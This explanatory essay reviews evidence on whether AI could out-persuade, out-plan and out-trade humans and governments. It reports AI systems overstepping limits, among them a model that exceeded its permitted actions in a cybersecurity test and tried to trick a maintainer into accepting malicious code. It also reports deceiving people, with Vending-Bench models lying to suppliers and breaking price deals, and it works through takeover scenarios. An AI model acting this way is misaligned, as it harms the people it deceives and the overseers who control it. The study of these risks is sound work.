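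The people facing the AI were skilled and had financial reasons to try hard. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten proposals, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The top performer in each expert group won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, receiving £15 if they matched the AI's effect and proportionally less if they fell short.

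| Human persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

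AI beat all four groups, and no individual persuader seems to have matched it. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, the highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which already have stronger successors.

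Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterward they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent interval −0.5 to 2.5), and AI still led by 4.1 points.

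### Speed more than eloquence

In one version of the second experiment, the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and pace, and its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Normally, the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

This tie is the best evidence that the AI won by fitting more into each conversation. When it was held to human speed and length, its messages were about as persuasive as a coached champion's. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected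 no further advantage from being an AI.

They don't know why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person. People may also assume that a long list means a strong case. The slowed AI made fewer claims, but participants also enjoyed it less and felt less understood by it. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far, however.

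In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence of superhuman speed, not superhuman quality. The speed advantage also depends on the medium. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, and people usually speak several times faster. The software also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. AI's lead might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where a listener can take in only so much from anyone, but the experiments did not test this.

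An AI that only matched these champion debaters would still matter if enough copies of it were running. A campaign might hire a few dozen such people, but an AI company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. This gives some support to the view that numbers and speed could be enough without superhuman insight.

Deception is also easier because the quantity of information matters so much to persuasion. In the experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a related 2025 result in which the chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also gave the most misinformation. A persuader could be dishonest for 14 minutes without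 consequences, but might face them over a year of advising the same minister.

### Getting people to act

People can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get them to donate money. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After each conversation, the participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

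The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15 pence per person. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, that the result is overstated because gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. AppcoUK's campaigns for the charity had brought in about £36.50 per donor. The participants were also giving away money the researchers had just given them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low. When they offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

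Signing a petition takes a little more effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The studies had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI is better at this than a good canvasser.

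These studies also cast doubt on whether speed explains the AI's advantage in getting people to act. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Supplying facts raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could combine all the strategies. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. The donation experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it's unclear whether the AI outperformed the canvassers because it was faster.

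A strategist can sometimes succeed just by getting sympathizers to act. The grid company doesn't need to convert a hostile legislator if it can get three friendly ones to turn up for the vote. But an AI that is good at this might still be poor at changing the minds of committed opponents, so a test of one ability doesn't measure the other.

### How AI caught up

AI's lead is recent. According to Linch, a 2024 test by the AI company Anthropic found its Claude 3 model roughly as persuasive as human writers, and a later review of seven studies found no significant difference between AI and people. Another 2024 study, which had no human persuaders for comparison, reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent and that the effect lasted two months.

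Much larger studies followed in 2025. AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) recounts that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages, and that using many facts helped a great deal. Tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference, despite years of worry about such targeting. Extra training for persuasiveness mattered more than model size, so a developer that wanted a more persuasive system could probably build one.

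*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) also tested AI on voters during the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and the campaign over a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted voters' preferences considerably more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on guard, but unlike most voters, they had also agreed to listen.

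A team of researchers in Zurich avoided this problem by secretly running accounts controlled by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of human users. In a similar OpenAI test, where contractors rated the arguments, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile.

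The accounts invented personal histories. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counselor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users hadn't agreed to be in an experiment, and some of them may have conceded out of respect for suffering that was made up. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Linch condemns its ethics but finds it more realistic than the laboratory tests, because anyone using AI for illegitimate ends would lie as well. The result is weak evidence, because the study was abandoned and its subjects had asked others to change their minds. But it does give some reason to suspect that experiments with honest persuaders understate how persuasive AI can be.

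### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm elections tested AI on people who weren't paid to listen. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The Republicans lost heavily, and Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

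Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for an effect in the polls. If the ads had won over many voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, because polls miss for many reasons and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Ads are also one-way messages, and in the experiments AI did best in other formats.

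Campaign texting is a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only with voters who reply. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters did. An AI assistant supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Wisconsin Public Radio reports just over 10,000 responses, or about 0.9 percent.

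Vector Political, an AI texting company, gives a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). But it also reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, or about 1 percent. Both figures could be right if each voter received several messages.

A rough calculation shows how much the reply rate matters. Suppose that 1.7 percent of targeted voters reply and that the conversation moves them by 12.9 points, about the average for AI in the experiments. The average shift among all the targeted voters is then

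0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

on the 100-point scale. To move the average by a full point, the campaign would need replies from nearly 8 percent of them. The two figures come from different populations, since one describes American voters who received an unexpected text and the other describes British volunteers who were earning money by talking. The people who reply to a campaign could be easier or harder to move than the volunteers were. By Vector Political's account, only 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, and a typical conversation in the experiments was about that long.

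The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that texted voters in January would have little effect on their opinions by November unless it kept talking to them.

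The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI saves. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saves only about a quarter to a half of the cost, even though the AI itself costs almost nothing.

Covert propaganda has had no visible success either. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far propaganda spreads to real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes a China-based operation whose accounts used AI to write polarizing posts for both sides of the political spectrum. This evidence is biased toward failures,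 because companies can report only the operations they catch, and successful ones may be harder to notice.

### Forethought's four tiers

Linch combines the laboratory and field evidence in a single judgment, using four tiers of persuasive ability:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating;
- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy;
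- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

In October 2026 Linch placed current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, even though AI systems had just beaten professional canvassers. One reason is that Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, creating ideologies and shaping what whole societies take for granted. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to experiments with artificial setups, and is moderately uncertain about this placement.

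The ranking mixes persuasive skill with the ability to get results in a particular setting. In the midterms, AI mainly lacked access to people willing to listen. A world champion debater who texted a million strangers would also get few replies, and that wouldn't show that the debater argued badly. On skill alone, AI should rank above the median professional in short written conversations about policy.

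Some AI systems already have that access. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the company behind a popular chatbot can reach them without sending unwanted texts. If the company trained the chatbot to favor one side, or if the chatbot had aims of its own, low reply rates to texts would not protect its users. The midterms tested campaigns' use of AI as a canvasser and provide almost no evidence about influence through chatbots that people already use.

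### What short chats leave untested

A persuader with months to work can build trust before asking for anything. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes AISI studies in which people increasingly sought AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that acted only moderately eager for a relationship. These studies don't show that people would make sacrifices for a chatbot they were fond of, but repeated contact might keep renewing a persuasive effect that fades after one conversation.

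Officials listen to advisers they trust, and an AI might become one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay, describes an AI that falsely tells a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them and supplies evidence for it. The essay's argument covers false claims that are plausible, hard to check and useful to the AI, but not ones as obviously false as 1 + 1 = 3. A politician who asked a second adviser, human or machine, might discover the lie, so the danger is greatest where one system supplies most of the information.

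An AI can also become less persuasive if people lose trust in it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it did worse with those whom the researchers had led to see it as politically biased. A government that suspected a foreign company's AI of serving that company could warn its officials, and the warning alone might make them somewhat harder to persuade.

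Researchers can't ethically mislead people about anything that might hurt them, which limits how they can study deception. Gausen reports that AI outperforms people at deceptive persuasion in experiments. But according to SuanNi's *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?*, Google DeepMind studied more than 10,000 people in three countries and found that AI models that used manipulative tactics more often weren't necessarily more successful. The results varied greatly with the task and the region.

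*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) reports that a model went beyond its permitted actions during a cybersecurity test that summer. Among other things, it used social engineering, trying to deceive the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code. This looks much more like strategy than a chat about policy does, because the model targeted a specific person with authority over something valuable, and agreeing would have harmed that person's own project. A single incident doesn't show how often such attempts would work. After two years of research with over 80,000 participants, AISI limits its claim that AI can outperform human experts to short text conversations.

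Participants in these experiments risked at most a few pounds, while a civil servant who betrays a ministry risks dismissal and prison. The civil servant also has colleagues, lawyers and procedures, so an AI's chance of success would depend heavily on how many people had to agree. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of persuading any given official, and each decided independently. If five particular officials all had to agree, the AI would succeed once in 100,000 tries. If any one of fifty officials could act alone, it would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, unless someone who refused reported the approach first. Requiring several signatures for every important decision would therefore give a ministry a lot of protection, even if its officials were no harder to persuade.

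### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. None of these experiments tests that prediction, because signing a petition takes a minute, and their objection to an earlier test with a £20 charity bonus applies even more strongly when the amount is £1.

The prediction is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, but its reasoning looks weaker than it did in April 2025. It rested on doubt that machines had much room to improve on trained people at this kind of task. AI has since beaten well-paid, well-prepared experts by a clear margin, at least in writing and when the stakes were low.

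The tie at human speed gives them a partial defense. They had said they were unsure how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing is a similar weakness. They also expect people to use AI themselves. A canvasser with an AI drafting the messages could send as many facts as an AI working alone, but the experiments blocked pasting and so did not test that combination.

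People can certainly be persuaded to act against their interests, since human fraudsters talk victims out of their savings every day. Researchers could run a fairer test by letting participants earn a week's wages, having AI and experienced salespeople try to talk them into a bad investment, and refunding any losses afterward. If AI beat the salespeople in that test by as much as it beat the canvassers over £1, the prediction would be very hard to defend.

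## Can AI plan and act better than its rivals over months or years?

Changing a regulator's mind is one step in a plan that may need hundreds. A company trying to take over the electricity grid might have to win over the regulator in March, a bank in June and a parliamentary committee a year later, while a ministry works against it. AI systems already beat the best people at several games that involve conflict and bluffing, and they complete some software tasks that would take an expert more than a working day. They have done much worse at running real businesses, and nobody seems to have tested one against a government.

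### What a government brings to the contest

The ministry has powers that don't depend on clever planning. Intelligence services can intercept the company's messages and recruit informants on its staff. Prosecutors can seize documents, courts can freeze accounts, and the government can outspend almost any firm or put thousands of specialists on the problem. The government can also recover from a misjudgment because it still collects taxes the next year, while a company that loses its license may go out of business.

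But no one in the government can use all of this at once. Intelligence officers may know about a bribe that they can't reveal in court. The treasury may want the foreign investment that the energy ministry opposes, and a new minister may drop the matter. This divided authority can also hurt the company, since any one of five public bodies can block a purchase that needs approval from all of them. But if the company already owns the grid and only needs the government not to act, one hesitant department may be enough to prevent action. An AI would therefore probably find it easier to prolong a government's indecision than to get it to do something new.

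Either way, the AI would have to pursue one goal for years and choose early moves that leave it good options however the ministry responds. It would also have to notice when part of the plan had failed and recover before the ministry took advantage.

### How errors add up

Long plans are hard because small risks accumulate. If each step has a probability p of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, a plan with n steps succeeds with probability

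(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 100-step plan with a 1 percent chance of a fatal error at each step succeeds 37 percent of the time. If that chance falls to 0.1 percent, the plan succeeds 90 percent of the time. The longest plan with an even chance of success has about 0.69/p steps, where p is the chance of a fatal error per step. That is 69 steps at the higher error rate and 693 at the lower one. A planner can therefore attempt plans ten times as long when its success rate on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent.

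Few errors are fatal if someone notices them in time. If the planner repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success rises to (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ. For 100 steps, this gives:

| Errors per step | None repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A planner that repairs nine in ten of its errors does better than one that makes a fifth as many errors but repairs none. Fallback plans also help. If two independent plans each have a 37 percent chance of working, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one works.

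The steps of a real plan don't succeed or fail independently. If the company's AI misjudges what the minister wants, that mistake can spoil twenty steps. Mistakes are also harder to repair against an opponent, because a failed bribe can alert the ministry, leaving the government better prepared for the second plan.

### Games of bluff and negotiation

Games are the cleanest contests with opponents. Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses, by more if the result was a surprise. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

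1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of 64 percent, 200 points predicts 76 percent, and 400 points predicts 91 percent. The prediction depends only on the gap between two ratings, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players who produced it. A rating can also hide a weakness. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a flaw that other software had found, although the program would have beaten him easily in ordinary play.

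Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but politicians and generals have to guess what the other side knows. Machines have learned to handle some of this uncertainty. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, where players have to mix bluffs and honest bets unpredictably so that their bets don't reveal their cards. In Stratego, players see where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. The program Ataraxos surpassed the best human Stratego players in 2025, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars.

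Stratego has two players, and one's gain is the other's loss. Every game of this kind has a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and a program can approach it by playing against itself. That guarantee doesn't hold when several players can help one another, as in politics.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, is much closer to that situation. Seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to match them. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This was a strong result, but its opponents were league regulars rather than world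 champions, and they didn't know that one of the players was a machine.

An earlier program learned a no-message version of Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. The way it learned to play fitted badly with that of programs trained on human games. An AI political strategist trained only against copies of itself could have the same problem, since its allies would be people.

### Simulated nuclear crises

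Recent war games have put general-purpose language models in charge of states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

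| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Total, excluding self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Winning two games for each loss corresponds to an Elo lead of about 120 points, but a player no better than its opponents would win at least 8 games out of 12 about 19 percent of the time. The totals are therefore weak evidence of which model is strongest. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that its rivals learned to ignore it, but in games with deadlines it escalated sharply as time ran out. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

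Some of the play looks like real strategy. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which built trust, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last one. Payne leaves open whether this was long-term planning or a reaction to the deadline.

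The models were also very aggressive. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, and even GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Threats rarely worked, since rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

The design probably encouraged some of this. The rules gave each model separate public and private choices, which invites bluffing. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, and nobody would die in a simulated nuclear war.

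The larger limitation is that the models played only against each other. Such a tournament can reveal habits, such as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, and rank the models against one another, but it can't show how any of them would do against people. Claude's rivals never adjusted to its habit of going further than it had announced, although they could see the pattern in their records. A foreign ministry might have noticed the pattern and adjusted by the third crisis.

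Other war games have similar limits. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five models in an earlier simulation escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In a comparison from the same year, which Payne cites, models and national security experts faced the same US–China crisis, and the models were more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set AI players against each other in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and they think the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

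Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that when a language model also referees a war game, its words determine both what a player tries and what happens as a result. A plan can therefore succeed because it is convincingly worded. Matlin argues that no war game of this kind should inform military doctrine or policy without an auditable case that it is safe to use. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that copied human decisions well would capture how weird people are.

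### Running a business for a year

War games last a few dozen turns, but a run of *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. It has to deal with suppliers that may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and with customers who demand refunds. The run is long enough for a model that drifts off course to lose all its money.

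Models generally no longer do this. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and according to Andon Labs the best models work steadily all year and find good prices. They still have a lot of room for improvement, since by one calculation a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much.

Competition lowers profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone but $10,530 with two rivals at the same location. It still won three of the four games. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon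 sold below it. These crude tricks worked on simulated businesses, which can't sue as real ones could.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest models on general measures of capability, came only twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that bankruptcies and complaints were traps, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore understate its skill. The score may also reflect a weakness, because a strategist that wrongly suspects a trap will miss real opportunities.

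Real shops are harder to run than simulated ones. In June 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the model lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for next to nothing. In a second phase, with stronger models and better tools, the business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models. People could still manipulate the model running the shop, and it still made legal mistakes.

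The latest test gives models even more freedom, and they have done badly so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and run them for real customers. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. The best of them lost $18. New businesses often lose money at first, and many human founders would do no better. But finding strangers who will pay for something is a basic way to gain resources, and the argument that a superintelligence could start on a laptop and become very powerful depends on that ability.

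### Freelance projects and time horizons

AI has improved much faster at work that someone else has defined. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

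Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects but finished well behind it in the vending business. This is some evidence against the idea that a model strong in one skill will be strong in others, although Fable's suspicion of the test complicates the comparison. A model that does well on freelance projects may also still fall short of what an employer needs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

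The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that a model succeeds at on half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the model is usually several times faster. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

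Time horizons have grown exponentially. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts them at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure has a wide 95 percent interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. That same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

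Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

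A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a conspiracy. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete four-hour tasks about 80 percent of the time and would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. In practice, failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR reported that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help with the last group but not with the tasks the model always fails.

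### From tests to politics

These results apply to politics mainly where the work resembles programming. An AI that can finish a two-day programming job can probably draft a bill, trace the ownership of a bank or prepare a thousand pages of evidence for a court. Such work is a large part of any campaign, and a ministry that does it slowly will be at a disadvantage.

AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at tasks software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since METR rates the latest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Choosing which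 minister to approach is more like designing a useful test than fixing a program, because software can't check the answer.

Slow feedback may be the most serious obstacle. An AI writing software can fix most of its mistakes within minutes, because errors show up as soon as the program runs. An AI running a vending machine can see its sales every day. A planner who misjudges a coalition partner may not find out until the vote, when it's too late to fix the mistake. In the table of 100-step plans, slower feedback moves an AI from the right-hand column toward the left. With the same 1 percent error rate, it might complete 90 percent of its software projects and 37 percent of its political ones.

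Governments can also change the rules during the contest, which no Diplomacy player can do. And people look for weaknesses once they know they are dealing with a machine. Pelrine needed software to find a flaw, but the employees at Anthropic discovered on their own that they could get cheap tungsten through a friendly chat.

Human planners face the same slow feedback and changing rules, and their plans often fail. An AI would only have to plan better than a rival ministry, and a system that kept the same goal throughout might have an advantage over officials who change jobs every two years. It could also consider far more of the ministry's possible responses, though AI is still weak at forecasting how people will react to its own moves.

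No published study seems to have pitted an AI against a human institution that was trying to stop it. CICERO's opponents were individuals playing for fun. The security experts in the 2024 comparison answered the same questions as the models and never played against them. Project Vend comes closest to a contest with an organization, but the employees were customers amusing themselves, without lawyers or a budget. They still outwitted the first version.

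## Could one actor steer markets and economies?

The AI systems that ran shops in these tests earned a few thousand dollars at best. People who worry about superintelligence often imagine a machine that "manipulates the economy" on a much larger scale to get what it wants. That phrase covers four activities. An actor can profit by predicting prices better than other traders. It can move prices by deceiving people. It can keep prices high alongside other sellers or traders, perhaps without any agreement. Or it can gain lasting influence as an owner, employer, lender or lobbyist. The company that wants the electricity grid might make a lot of money from good predictions, but it could get the grid only through lasting influence.

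### Profiting from better predictions

In July 2026 the founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another founder said their company's AI was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a market-neutral portfolio, which is designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Both founders were describing their own products, and Alexander notes that the stock market result could be luck.

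The best bots only match the best people at forecasting, so accuracy alone doesn't explain such profits. A person may need hours to find a mispriced bet and can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. Alexander asked the first founder whether the system could repeat its performance over the next seven months, which would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

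Stock and currency markets are much larger, but a big trader's own orders move the price there too. The usual estimate is the square-root rule:

price change ≈ c × σ × √(Q/V).

Here σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), Q is the order size, V is the total volume traded in a day, and c is a constant close to 1. With c = 1 and a volatility of 2 percent, an order of 1 percent of daily volume moves the price about 0.2 percent, and an order of 25 percent moves it about 1 percent.

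Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, checked the rule against every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. On average, price changes grew with order size to the power 0.489, and they attribute the small gap from 0.5 to a bias in the method. The average value of c was 0.84, which would lower the two price changes to about 0.17 and 0.84 percent. The rule also held for 1,293 active traders examined individually. Trading slowly doesn't seem to reduce the effect, since *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that it doesn't depend on how long an order takes to complete.

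The rule limits how much a good forecast is worth. Suppose a trader knows that a share is worth a fraction e more than its price, and the price climbs along the square-root curve as the trader buys. With c = 1, the best plan is to keep buying until the price reaches the true value, which takes an order of V(e/σ)². The average purchase happens two thirds of the way up, so the profit is

V × e³ / (3σ²).

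For a stock with $1 billion in daily trading and 2 percent volatility, knowing about a 1 percent mispricing is worth about $830,000, and knowing about a 2 percent mispricing is worth eight times as much. A trader who knew of such mispricings in hundreds of stocks every day would soon be very rich, but mispricings that large are hard to find, and rivals look for them too.

A trader who profits this way mostly pushes prices toward where they were going anyway. Holding a price away from its true value is far more expensive. If the rule still applied to such huge orders, pushing the same stock 10 percent above its value would require buying 25 days of its total trading volume, and the buyer would lose money when the price fell back.

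### Moving prices by deception

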